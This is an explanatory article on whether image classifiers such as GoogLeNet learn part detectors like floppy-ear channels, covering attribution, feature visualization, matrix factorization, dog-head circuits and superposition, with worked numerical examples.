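# Floppy Ears and Dog Breeds: Part Detectors Inside Image Classifiers

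## How image classifiers tell breeds apart, and what counts as a part detector

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows, such as "beagle" or "container ship". The classifiers that took over the field from 2012 onwards are convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from labelled photographs rather than chosen by a programmer. A part detector is a piece of such a network that responds to most instances of one part of an object, such as a dog's ear, and to little else. Any part detectors in a network are a by-product of training, so researchers have to find them by inspecting the network.

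Researchers disagree about how often image classifiers learn part detectors. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) objected that most of the evidence came from casual looks at a few images, and its own count found detectors for only 34 of 105 labelled parts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and colleagues, 2018) presented a classifier in which detectors for floppy ears seemed to raise the score for "Labrador retriever". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a field split between people who take meaningful detectors almost for granted and people who think the past sightings were mistakes.

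### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each, for red, green and blue. The first layer passes a set of small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of weights, say five pixels by five. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. For filter $c$ at position $(x, y)$:

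$$a_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\, p_i(x,y)\Big)$$

where the $p_i$ are the values in the patch around that position, the $w_{c,i}$ are the filter's weights and $b_c$ is the constant. The result is an activation, and it is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Because the same filter runs at every position, it yields a whole grid of activations, in effect a map of where its pattern occurs. A channel is one such detector, applied across the image. Papers also call it a filter, a unit or a neuron, sometimes all three within a few pages.

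The second layer applies the same operation to the first layer's maps instead of the colours, the third layer applies it to the second layer's maps, and so on. Each step widens the region of the photograph that can influence a single activation, so a channel late in the network can respond to something as large as a head. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* represents each layer as a block with two axes for position and a third for the channel. The Labrador study used GoogLeNet, a winner of the main image-recognition contest in 2014. One layer of this network holds hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations.

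Near the end of the network, position drops out. GoogLeNet averages each channel's map over the whole image, which leaves one number per channel, and "unit" is a convenient name for such a number. The score for class $k$, which engineers call a logit, is then a weighted sum of the units $u_c$:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_c w_{k,c}\, u_c$$

The last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Under the usual formula, the odds between two classes $j$ and $k$ are $e^{z_j - z_k}$, so the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. A unit that adds the same amount to every class's score therefore has no effect on the label.

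Training sets the network's weights using about a million photographs, each labeled with its class but not with parts such as ears. An algorithm goes through the photographs repeatedly, and for each one it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct class more probable.

### Why dogs

Dog breeds are the usual place to look for part detectors because so many image classifiers were trained on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used a subset with 1,000 classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers replaced 90 of those classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. By their count, the subset has contained 120 breeds ever since, each with at least 732 training photographs. Other counts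 differ slightly, presumably because of borderline animals such as wild dogs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) groups 118 consecutive classes as "Dog", and *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds 126 dog-related classes.

On any of these counts, about one class in eight is a dog, and the contest gave no credit for a near miss. Russakovsky and colleagues tried a measure that penalized mistaking one breed for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship, but it ranked the entries in the same order and they dropped it. A network has to tell breeds apart to do well on this test. Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and find it unsurprising that it contains many channels for dog features.

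All dog breeds have two ears, a snout, four legs and a coat, so detecting an ear can help to tell a dog from a ship but not a Labrador from a husky. Breeds differ in size and in the form of these parts, such as whether the ears hang or stand, how long the snout is and how the coat lies. A detector for floppy ears narrows the choice only to a group of breeds, since beagles and golden retrievers have them as well as Labradors. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts the dog classes into groups that look alike, including groups of 26 terriers, 31 toy dogs and 10 retriever-like breeds. Some groups overlap. The Boston bull, for example, is in a group with the pugs and boxers and also in the toy dog group.

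Researchers who want dogs alone often use Stanford Dogs, which Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues assembled from ImageNet and described in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. It has 120 classes and 20,580 photographs, about 180 per class, each with a box drawn around the dog. Their examples show why no single part is enough to tell all the breeds apart. The basset hound and the bloodhound have very similar faces but differ in colour, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colours but different faces. Dogs of the same breed also vary in age, pose and coat, and owners clip them and dress them up. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry to the 2012 contest's special task on dog breeds, shows similar variation in pictures of huskies and adds that people without expert knowledge often find the task hard too. Many of the Stanford photographs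 also contain humans and furniture, which a classifier could use as cues.

Modern networks nevertheless do well. *PCNN* (2023) reports accuracies of 78.75%, 82.58% and 85.82% on Stanford Dogs for versions of ResNet, a common convolutional design, with 18, 34 and 50 layers. These figures may slightly overstate the networks' ability, since all three were pretrained on ImageNet and the test photographs also come from ImageNet.

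The idea that ears matter is older than these networks. Liu, Kanazawa and colleagues (2012), in *Dog Breed Classification Using Part Localization*, built a system that found the dog's face, then the eyes and nose, and used those to estimate where each candidate breed's ears should be. It named the right breed 67% of the time on 8,351 photographs of 133 breeds, and locating the parts accurately improved the result significantly. Liu and colleagues singled out ears as a part whose position and appearance "vary greatly between breeds". Ears therefore carry information about breed, at least for a system designed to locate them. But this approach requires people to mark parts on the training photographs, which is slow, and the survey *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021) notes a shift since 2016 towards methods that learn from the image's label alone. A standard ImageNet classifier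 also learns this way. It could learn to detect ears, and doing so might help it tell breeds apart, but whether it does has to be tested.

### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who points to a channel and says the network recognised a Labrador by its floppy ears is making three claims: that the channel responds to ears (response), that the score for "Labrador retriever" depends on that channel (dependence), and that "floppy ears" describes what the network's decision was actually based on (faithfulness). People easily infer one from another, but each requires different evidence.

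A unit can respond to a part even though the classifier's scores don't depend on that unit. Consider an invented network with three units, for floppy ears, short coat and broad snout, and three classes, Labrador, golden retriever and husky. On one photograph of a Labrador, the ear unit's activation is 5, the coat unit's is 3 and the snout unit's is 2. The Labrador score is twice the coat unit plus the snout unit, which makes 8. The golden retriever score is the coat unit plus the snout unit, which makes 5, and the husky score is the snout unit alone, which is 2. The ear unit has a weight of zero in all three scores, so setting its activation to zero would change none of them. It may still detect floppy ears very well, and its activation would be strongly linked to the network's answers, because Labradors and golden retrievers have floppy ears and huskies do not.

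Researchers call that last operation ablation. They set a channel's activation to zero, or to a baseline such as its average, run the rest of the network as before and measure how the output changes. In the invented network, the weights show the effect directly, but a real network has many layers between the channel and the scores, so researchers have to run the experiment. If the output barely changes, the channel may have done nothing, or another channel may have carried the same information.

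If the ear unit has a weight of one for both retrievers, the scores become 13 for Labrador, 10 for golden retriever and 2 for husky. Ablating the unit lowers the Labrador score by 5 points, so that score depends on the unit. But the Labrador's lead over the golden retriever stays at 3 points. "It has floppy ears" therefore explains part of the Labrador's lead over the husky, but not why the network answered Labrador rather than golden retriever. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind.

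An explanation can also be unfaithful because it gives a channel the wrong name. A channel named a floppy-ear detector may actually respond to soft folds of short brown fur, which include many floppy ears and perhaps a crumpled blanket. If a dog is lying on the blanket, the channel may raise the Labrador score because of the blanket rather than the ears. Olah and colleagues remark that people often lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". They also describe polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so any single-word name for it will be wrong for some photographs.

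### Measuring a detector

Response is the easiest of these claims to quantify. According to Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, a good part detector should find most instances of the part, and the part should be present when the detector responds. The standard measures are recall, the share of ears that the channel finds, and precision, the share of its responses that fall on ears.

If 95 of a channel's 100 strongest responses in a set of photographs fall on ears, precision is 95%. If the photographs contain 1,000 ears in total, recall is 9.5%. Papers usually introduce a channel with a gallery of its strongest responses, which would look almost perfect here even though the channel missed about nine in ten ears. Including weaker responses finds more ears but adds more mistakes. For example, the strongest 2,000 responses might include 600 ears, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 30%.

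Low recall doesn't always count against a channel. If only 300 of the 1,000 ears are floppy and all 95 hits are among them, the channel finds about 32% of floppy ears, and other channels may detect the rest. Recall depends on what the people who labelled the photographs counted as one part.

Counting hits requires a rule for when a detector's response falls on an ear. The usual rule takes two boxes, one around the labelled ear and one around the region the detector picks out, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection-over-union (IoU), ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A box of the right size shifted sideways by four tenths of its width scores 60/140, or 0.43. That passes the threshold of 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues use but fails the 0.5 that is standard for whole objects.

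An IoU threshold penalizes small parts most. Russakovsky and colleagues describe an object 10 pixels square inside a detection box 20 pixels square. The box is off by about 5 pixels in each dimension, no worse than the average human annotator, but its IoU is only 100/400, or 0.25. They therefore loosened the threshold for small objects. Ears are small, and the region that influences a channel in a late layer is usually much larger than an ear, so a channel can respond reliably to ears and still score badly unless researchers first trim its box to fit.

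Average precision combines all this into one number. The channel's responses are ranked from strongest to weakest, and the precision is recorded each time a new ear appears. These values are averaged over all the ears, with zero for any ear that never appears. For example, with four ears, the ranked responses might be to an ear, an ear, a blanket, an ear, and then only blankets. The precision is 1 at the first ear, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the fourth ear contributes 0, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. Versions of the formula differ in detail. The channel with 95 ears in its top 100 could not score above 0.095 if it responded to no others, however clean its gallery looked.

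### Which evidence bears on which claim

None of these measures tests dependence or faithfulness, so research on part detectors has used several methods. Case studies like the Labrador one show what a channel responds to and estimate how much it added to a class score, but they do not test whether the score depends on it. Connection weights show how simpler channels combine into a more complex one, which strengthens a claim about response by supplying the mechanism. Comparison with labelled parts measures response over many photographs, for single channels or learned combinations of them, but does not measure dependence. Ablation tests dependence directly. Researchers also alter the ears, fur or background in images to test whether the decision is based on the ears or on something that tends to accompany them. These altered images do not identify the channel responsible, but together with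 ablation they come closest to a test of faithfulness. Experiments with people test whether someone who has the explanation can predict the network's answer on a new photograph. A faithful explanation should help, although a person may predict correctly without one on an easy photograph.

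## The Labrador case: from floppy-ear channels to the class score

The evidence that GoogLeNet counts floppy ears towards the label "Labrador retriever" comes from one photograph of a puppy and a kitten. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presented it in *Distill* in March 2018. The article's opening figure shows the channels that contributed most to each of two possible labels for the photograph, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". A few days later, in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, Olah (2018) explained to general readers that the network detects a floppy ear, which makes it more likely to label the image a Labrador or a beagle.

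That sentence relies on two techniques. The channel's name comes from feature visualization, and its connection to the class score comes from attribution. Olah and colleagues applied both to a layer called mixed4d, the output of the sixth of nine consecutive blocks of filters that make up most of GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced the network, lists 528 channels for this layer. Each covers a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so one photograph produces 103,488 activations there. Three more blocks, an averaging step and a weighted sum for each class lie between mixed4d and the class scores, and much of the uncertainty in the Labrador case comes from these later steps.

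### Naming a channel with a picture

A list of activations is hard to read. Even an expert learns almost nothing from "neuron 538 fired a little bit", the example given in the announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Olah's team therefore attached an image to every channel and called the collection a semantic dictionary. In the article's accompanying code, the dictionary lists the four most strongly activated channels at whichever position the reader points to. Many of the images resemble things people have words for, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

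*Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article by Olah and two of the same colleagues, explains how to make such an image. A program starts from random noise and measures how strongly the chosen channel responds to it. It then works out, for every pixel, which small change would increase the response, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. In symbols, it looks for the image

$$I^{*} = \arg\max_I \Big[ \sum_{x,y} a_c(x,y;\,I) \;-\; \lambda R(I) \Big]$$

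where $a_c(x,y;\,I)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$ when the network processes image $I$, and $R$ is a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on images that look unnatural.

Without the penalty, the program produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel but resembles nothing in a photograph. One remedy is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, although this also discourages genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes can grow. A third uses a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can't tell whether an ear in the picture came from the channel or from the second network. Olah's team avoided this remedy when they checked what GoogLeNet's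 channels respond to.

Optimized images can help separate features that occur together in the photographs that excite a channel most. For example, one channel in an earlier layer, mixed4a, responds most strongly to photographs of animal faces, but *Feature Visualization* shows that its optimized image contains mainly snouts. The photographs alone could not separate the two, because every animal face in them had a snout. The same problem applies to floppy ears, which in photographs nearly always come with a dog's head and fur.

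An optimized image can mislead too, because it usually shows only one version of what excites the channel. Another channel in mixed4a produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might reasonably have called it a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and his coauthors then optimized several images together, with a penalty for similarity. Some of the new images had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upwards. The channel seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that excited it broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in surface and colour. This check also needs care, because the similarity penalty can itself introduce stray details such as eyes.

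A picture that looks like a floppy ear is a good reason to test a channel on photographs of ears, but it is weaker evidence that the channel detects them than it first appears. *Feature Visualization* applied the same procedure to random mixtures of channels and often got pictures that seemed meaningful, though less often than for single channels. Researchers have since tested how much such pictures help people predict a channel's response.

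Several channels in mixed4d are called "floppy ear." *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes them as differing slightly in the droopiness and length of the ears they respond to and in the surrounding context. If a channel responds more to an ear beside a broad forehead than to the same ear alone, "floppy ear" describes only part of what it detects. The article also warns that a word loses detail that the picture keeps. It shows what these channels respond to but does not measure how reliably they do so, as it gives no precision or recall for any of them.

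### From the channel to the class score

A strong activation on the puppy's ear shows only that the channel responded. To estimate how much the response added to the Labrador score, Olah and colleagues multiply each activation by the rate at which the score would rise if that activation rose. That rate is the gradient, and adding up the products over all positions gives the channel's contribution:

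$$A_{c \to k} = \sum_{x,y} a_c(x,y)\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_c(x,y)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. If a channel has an activation of 4 at one position and zero elsewhere, and the Labrador score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of activation there, the channel's contribution is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. A negative gradient gives a negative contribution, so a channel that responds strongly to the kitten can lower the Labrador score.

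This linear approximation assumes that the rate measured at the present activation stays the same down to zero. The operations between mixed4d and the class scores are weighted sums, steps that replace negative values with zero, and pooling steps that keep the largest of several neighbouring values. As long as every later channel stays on the same side of zero and every largest value remains the largest, the score changes in strict proportion to the activations, so the approximation is exact for small changes. Removing a channel is a large change, and the rate may shift on the way.

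Suppose a later channel adds an ear activation of 5 to a coat activation of 3, subtracts 6, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then adds the result, 2, to the Labrador score. Both gradients are 1, so the formula attributes 5 points to the ear and 3 to the coat. If the ear activation fell to zero, the sum would be negative, so the channel would add nothing and the score would fall by only 2 points. The formula overstates the ear's effect because it ignores the constant of 6 and the cut-off at zero.

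The gradient can also miss an effect completely. For example, the floppy-ear channel might suppress a later channel for upright ears that lowers the Labrador score. The upright-ear channel computes 4 minus the floppy-ear activation and replaces a negative result with zero. When the floppy-ear activation is 5, a small change in it leaves the upright-ear channel at zero, so the gradient is zero and attributes no effect to the floppy-ear channel. Removing the floppy-ear channel, however, would raise the upright-ear channel to 4 and lower the Labrador score. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists near-zero gradients of this kind, called gradient saturation, as a drawback of plain gradient methods.

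Pooling makes it hard to tell where in the photograph a contribution came from. If a channel responds with 5 and 4 at two neighbouring positions on an ear and the pooling step keeps only the 5, the entire gradient goes to the first position. The resulting maps over positions look noisy, so for these maps Olah's team divided the gradient in proportion to the activations and cancelled a checkerboard pattern that pooling creates. This makes the maps easier to read, but they no longer show the exact effect of small changes in the original network.

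The formula also applies to a class's score, not its probability, which depends on the other classes' scores too. Both Olah's plain account and the announcement mention beagles along with Labradors, so the detectors apparently raise both scores. The figure compares Labrador with tiger cat, which suits a photograph of a dog and a cat but doesn't explain why the network favoured a Labrador over other dogs with hanging ears.

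### Six groups in place of 528 channels

Going through 528 contributions one by one takes too long, and many of the channels respond to much the same thing. Olah and colleagues reduce the number with non-negative matrix factorization, a standard method for writing a large table as a sum of a few simple patterns. They lay out the mixed4d activations as a table with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. The method then approximates the table as

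$$a_c(x,y) \approx \sum_{g=1}^{6} s_g(x,y)\, v_{g,c}, \qquad s_g(x,y) \ge 0,\;\; v_{g,c} \ge 0$$

Each group $g$ has a map $s_g$ that shows where it is active and a recipe $v_g$ that lists how much of each channel it contains. For example, a group for the puppy's head might have a map with high values over the head and a recipe with large entries for ear, snout and fur channels. The program chooses the maps and recipes to make the squared error of the approximation as small as it can. The maps and recipes for six groups contain 4,344 numbers in total, about a twenty-fourth as many as the original table.

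The network replaces negative activations with zero, and the method keeps the groups non-negative as well, so groups can only add to one another. Without this rule, a large positive entry in one group could cancel a large negative entry in another. Olah's team found that the rule makes the approximation less efficient but the groups more independent and easier to interpret. The factorization ignores which positions are neighbours, and *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) points out that shuffling the rows of the table would not change the result. If a group's map covers one compact region, such as a head, that pattern therefore comes from the activations.

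A group's contribution to a class score follows from the same formula as a channel's, with the group's share of each activation in place of the whole activation:

$$A_{g \to k} = \sum_{x,y} \sum_c s_g(x,y)\, v_{g,c}\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_c(x,y)}$$

The code notebook released with the article runs this calculation on the photograph of the puppy and kitten, using six groups in mixed4d and the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The table below gives the results to two decimal places, with the differences calculated before rounding.

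| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Sum | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

The last column matters most because the odds between two classes depend only on the difference between their scores. Groups 1 and 2 together favour the Labrador by 8.32 points, and groups 5 and 6 reduce that lead by 4.60. Group 4 raises both scores by almost the same amount, so it hardly affects the choice. Group 3 favours the Labrador by 0.78 because it lowers the tiger cat score more than the Labrador score, although it would look like evidence against a Labrador from the first column alone.

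If the 4.54-point lead were the full difference between the class scores, the Labrador would be about 94 times as probable as the tiger cat, since $e^{4.54} \approx 94$. The true odds may be quite different because the six groups only approximate the activations, and the part they miss affects the scores too. The formula also omits the constants in the later layers, which can favour one class over the other. The notebook doesn't print the class scores, so we can't tell from its output how much of the network's actual preference the 4.54 points account for.

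A reader also can't tell from the printed numbers which group contains the ears. The notebook sorts the groups from left to right by where each is most active in the photograph. The two that favour the Labrador most come first and the two that favour the cat come last, as expected if the puppy sits on the left and the kitten on the right. To identify what a group represents, a reader has to look at its map and at a feature visualization of its recipe, which the notebook also draws. Even a group that plainly covers the ears may include snout and fur channels that respond nearby, in which case its contribution of nearly 4 points comes from all of them together. The figure for group 1 or group 2 therefore doesn't measure how much floppy ears added to the Labrador score.

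The groups also apply only to this photograph. Olah's team compute a new set for each image and advise against reusing it for another, so group 1 here has no counterpart in the next picture of a Labrador. Later methods can use the same groups across images. *Deep Feature Factorization* stacks the tables from many images and factorizes them together, and *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) illustrates each of the resulting groups with examples from the training photographs. *CRAFT* (2022) computes a fixed set of recipes once, then finds the mixture of them that best fits the activations of any new image. With a fixed set, a researcher can at least ask whether the same group appears in different pictures of Labradors.

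All versions that fit only the activations share another weakness, because a pattern can account for much of the activation in a layer and still have little effect on the class score. *FACE* (2025) warns that the groups can look meaningful to people while missing the features the network relies on, and it adds a term to the factorization to preserve the classifier's predictions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already explained that one can fit the groups to the activations, the gradients or the attributions, depending on whether one wants to know what the network detected, what would change its output or what caused its present output. The six groups above fit the activations, so they summarize what mixed4d detected, and the notebook then attaches contributions to them.

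### The Lakeland terrier, where the sum is exact

Three years earlier, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had connected dog features to a breed's score without any approximation. They looked at the last convolutional layer, where each class score is simply the weighted sum of units $u_c$ described earlier. Written out over the image's $N$ positions, it is

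$$z_k = \sum_c w_{k,c}\, u_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} \sum_c w_{k,c}\, a_c(x,y)$$

Zhou and colleagues set the usual added constant to zero because they found that it made little or no difference to accuracy. Each term $w_{k,c}\,u_c$ is then exactly the unit's contribution. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score by that amount, and multiplying activation by gradient gives the same number, because the gradient is the weight. The Labrador case needs an approximation only because mixed4d is further back in the network.

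The double sum can also be read by position. Adding up the weighted activations at each position gives a class activation map,

$$M_k(x,y) = \sum_c w_{k,c}\, a_c(x,y)$$

which shows how much each place in the photograph contributed to class $k$. For the briard, a long-haired sheepdog, the map in their paper highlights the animal's head. Zhou's team tested the maps on whole objects by drawing a box around the brightest region. Their version of GoogLeNet had no boxes to learn from, yet it failed to give both the right class and a good enough box within five guesses on only 43% of validation images. Maps made by tracing the gradient back to the pixels of the ordinary GoogLeNet failed on about 51%. The test supports the maps as a guide to where an object is, but it did not score them on ears or snouts.

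To see which units mattered for a breed, the team modified AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. AlexNet does not end in an averaging step, so they replaced its final layers with convolutional layers followed by averaging, then retrained the network. This raised the error on the first guess from 42.6% to 44.9%. They then ranked the units by their weight for a class and looked at the image regions that activated the top units most. For the Lakeland terrier, a small wire-haired breed, the important units detected dog faces and body fur.

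The arithmetic here is exact, but the units' names are no more reliable than in the Labrador case, because Zhou and colleagues chose them by looking at the images that activated each unit most strongly. The ranking also uses only the weights, so the top units may not be the ones that contributed most to the score for a particular photograph. A unit with a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.1 adds 0.2 points, while one with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 3 adds 1.5. A large weight for the Lakeland terrier helps distinguish it from other terriers only if their weights for the same unit are smaller.

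At the last layer, each unit's contribution to the class score is exact, but the important units in this example detected features as large as a face. Olah's team found detectors for more specific features, such as the droop of an ear, in the middle of GoogLeNet, but had to estimate their effect on the score.

### Doubts about the method

Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and discuss two doubts about them. One is whether a channel means the same thing from one image to the next. They reply that they had examined GoogLeNet's channels by optimizing images without a second network, by looking at photographs that excite a channel to different degrees, and by searching for varied images that excite it. Many channels were consistent, but others were polysemantic. They argue that it can be useful to think of a channel as a detector even if it isn't flawless, and that its misfires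 can be interesting too. That is reasonable for someone exploring a network, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether an ear raised the score in a given photograph, because the channel may have misfired on that photograph.

The other doubt concerns attribution. Other researchers had found several attribution methods unreliable, and the article raises the possibility that the whole idea is flawed, since inputs may produce an output jointly. In the example above, the later channel passed on only the amount by which the ear and coat activations together exceeded 6. If the ear's 5 is added first, it has no effect, and the coat's 3 then raises the output by 2, so the coat seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, the ear gets it. Attributions that depend on the order in which inputs are added are called path-dependent. Olah's team answer that neighbouring layers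 have an almost linear relation, which makes attribution between them well founded, and that in their experience attribution from high-level channels to the output is much more consistent than attribution from pixels. The argument from linearity does not cover a jump from mixed4d across three blocks to the class score. Their experience with high-level channels does apply, but they report it as an impression, without measurements. The article doesn't report the direct check, which would be to remove the floppy-ear channels and measure how far the Labrador score falls.

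Olah's team worked with GoogLeNet because its channels seemed unusually meaningful, although they did not know why this was so. They released their code so that others could try other networks, and suggested in the accompanying notes that groups of channels may work better where single channels are less clean. One convincing example is enough to show that floppy-ear channels exist, but a network chosen for its meaningful channels cannot show how common such channels are in image classifiers. The article also does not show how often the floppy-ear channels contribute as much on other pictures of Labradors as they do on this photograph. Later researchers have measured channels' contributions over many images to answer such questions.

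*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives similar evidence for dogs' legs. It divides a class score among channels by a different rule, passing the score back through the network layer by layer. In one example, a cluster of four similar channels responds to various kinds of dog legs, much as several GoogLeNet channels respond to floppy ears. Channel 328, around which the cluster forms, and channel 282 both contributed strongly to the classification of a short-haired, bright-coloured dog. Agreement between two attribution rules makes it less likely that channels for dog parts are an accident of one formula. It reveals little about how often such cases occur, because a network with hundreds of channels in a layer and a thousand classes offers many pairings of channel and photograph, and a researcher can pick the clearest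 as an illustration.

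## How dog-head detectors are built from simpler ones

Researchers chose the name "floppy ear" by looking at what excites a channel. A channel's incoming weights provide a separate check, because they show which earlier channels produce its response and where in the image each must be active. Olah and colleagues made this check in *Zoom In*, where their main animal example is a group of channels in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to dogs' heads.

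### Reading the weights

After the first layer, a channel $c$ computes its activation from the channels $d$ of the layer before it:

$$a_c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_c + \sum_d \sum_{i,j} w_{c,d}(i,j)\, a_d(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

The offsets $i$ and $j$ cover a small window, say five positions by five, so each pair of channels has its own grid of weights. Activity in the earlier channel raises the later channel's activation where the weight is positive (excitation) and lowers it where the weight is negative (inhibition). A head detector with positive weights in the top half of the grid for an eye channel, and in the bottom half of the grid for a snout channel, would respond best to an eye above a snout.

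First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they apply directly to colours. A weight between two later channels can be interpreted only after someone has worked out what both channels respond to, so a wrong name for the earlier channel leads to a wrong reading of the weights that leave it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah estimates that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 channels quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The published grids simplify the network a little, because many InceptionV1 channels are computed in two steps and Olah's team multiply the two sets of weights, ignoring the cut-off at zero between the steps.

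### Heads facing left and right

In this literature, a circuit is a set of channels and the weights that connect them. The dog-head circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, ending just before mixed4d, where the floppy-ear channels are. The first three layers have two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, a channel gets positive weights from its own pathway and negative weights from the other. The pathways merge in the fourth layer, where some channels have positive weights from both and so respond to a head facing either way.

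An invented example shows the effect of the negative weights. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing detector. The next layer computes $L' = \max(0, L - R)$ and $R' = \max(0, R - L)$, and the merged detector adds $L'$ and $R'$. A dog facing mostly right gives $R = 5$ and $L = 2$, so the merged detector's activation is 3. A patch of fur that activates both detectors at 4 gives 0. A detector that only added $L$ and $R$ would respond more strongly to the fur (8) than to the dog (7). Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The inhibition works only within the small window, so two dogs facing each other across a photograph don't necessarily cancel out.

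The positions of the weights are also consistent with this interpretation. Some channels respond to a head and neck facing one way, and their weights for the head are positive only on the side where the head would be. At the merging step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts meet at one point.

A gallery of top photographs could not have revealed any of this. In his slides, Olah asks how anyone can know that channel 409 in mixed4b, which responds to dogs' heads, isn't a snout detector with a large window or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. All three detectors could have the same gallery, just as the snout channel in mixed4a had a gallery of whole faces. The channel's optimized image combines a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which counts against both alternatives. The weights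 show whether the arrangement matters. A simpler channel could respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and so to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had instead produced separate pathways for the two directions.

An account of the weights can also be used to predict the effect of changing them. According to Olah's slides, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector makes the network misclassify animals that face right, as expected, but the slides don't report how often this happens or how left-facing animals are affected. The most demanding test is to write a circuit's weights by hand, based on an understanding of how it works, and check whether it behaves like the original. Olah's group did this for curve detectors, which *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail, and the handmade detectors came close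 to the learned ones. *Zoom In* doesn't include a handmade dog-head detector. It also mentions more direct routes by which eyes, snouts and other parts influence the later head detectors, so the two pathways are only part of what drives them.

### Cars stored in dog channels

The same article gives the strongest reason to distrust a name like "ear detector". One channel in mixed4c, which Olah and colleagues regard as a clean car detector, has positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom. They expected to find another car detector in the next layer, mixed4d, but the weights spread the car response over several channels that mainly detect dog features. Olah and colleagues don't specify whether these channels include the floppy-ear channels in mixed4d.

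Olah and colleagues call this superposition. The network stores more features than it has channels by representing each feature as a combination of channels, and these combinations overlap. A layer with $n$ channels can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can have an enormous number that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes little confusion as long as the features rarely occur together, as with dogs and cars.

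In an invented example, three channels detect ears, snouts and fur. A dog's head activates each of them at 4, while a car activates the ear and fur channels at 3 and the snout channel at 0. A later channel can detect the car by computing ear plus fur minus twice snout, which gives 6 for the car and 0 for the dog. Another can detect the dog by computing ear plus fur plus twice snout minus 7, which gives 9 for the dog and, after the cut-off at zero, 0 for the car. The dog channel goes wrong only when a dog and a car fall within the same window, where it gives 15 instead of 9.

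In this example, a car alone never takes the ear channel above 3, so the channel's strongest responses all involve ears and its gallery would not reveal that it also responds to cars. But a response of 3 in a new photograph could come from a car or from a half-hidden ear, and multiplying activation by gradient would credit either one to "floppy ear". Superposition also means that information about ears may lie partly in channels with other names, and it makes weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if one channel with five meanings connects to another with five, a single connection stands for 25 possible relations.

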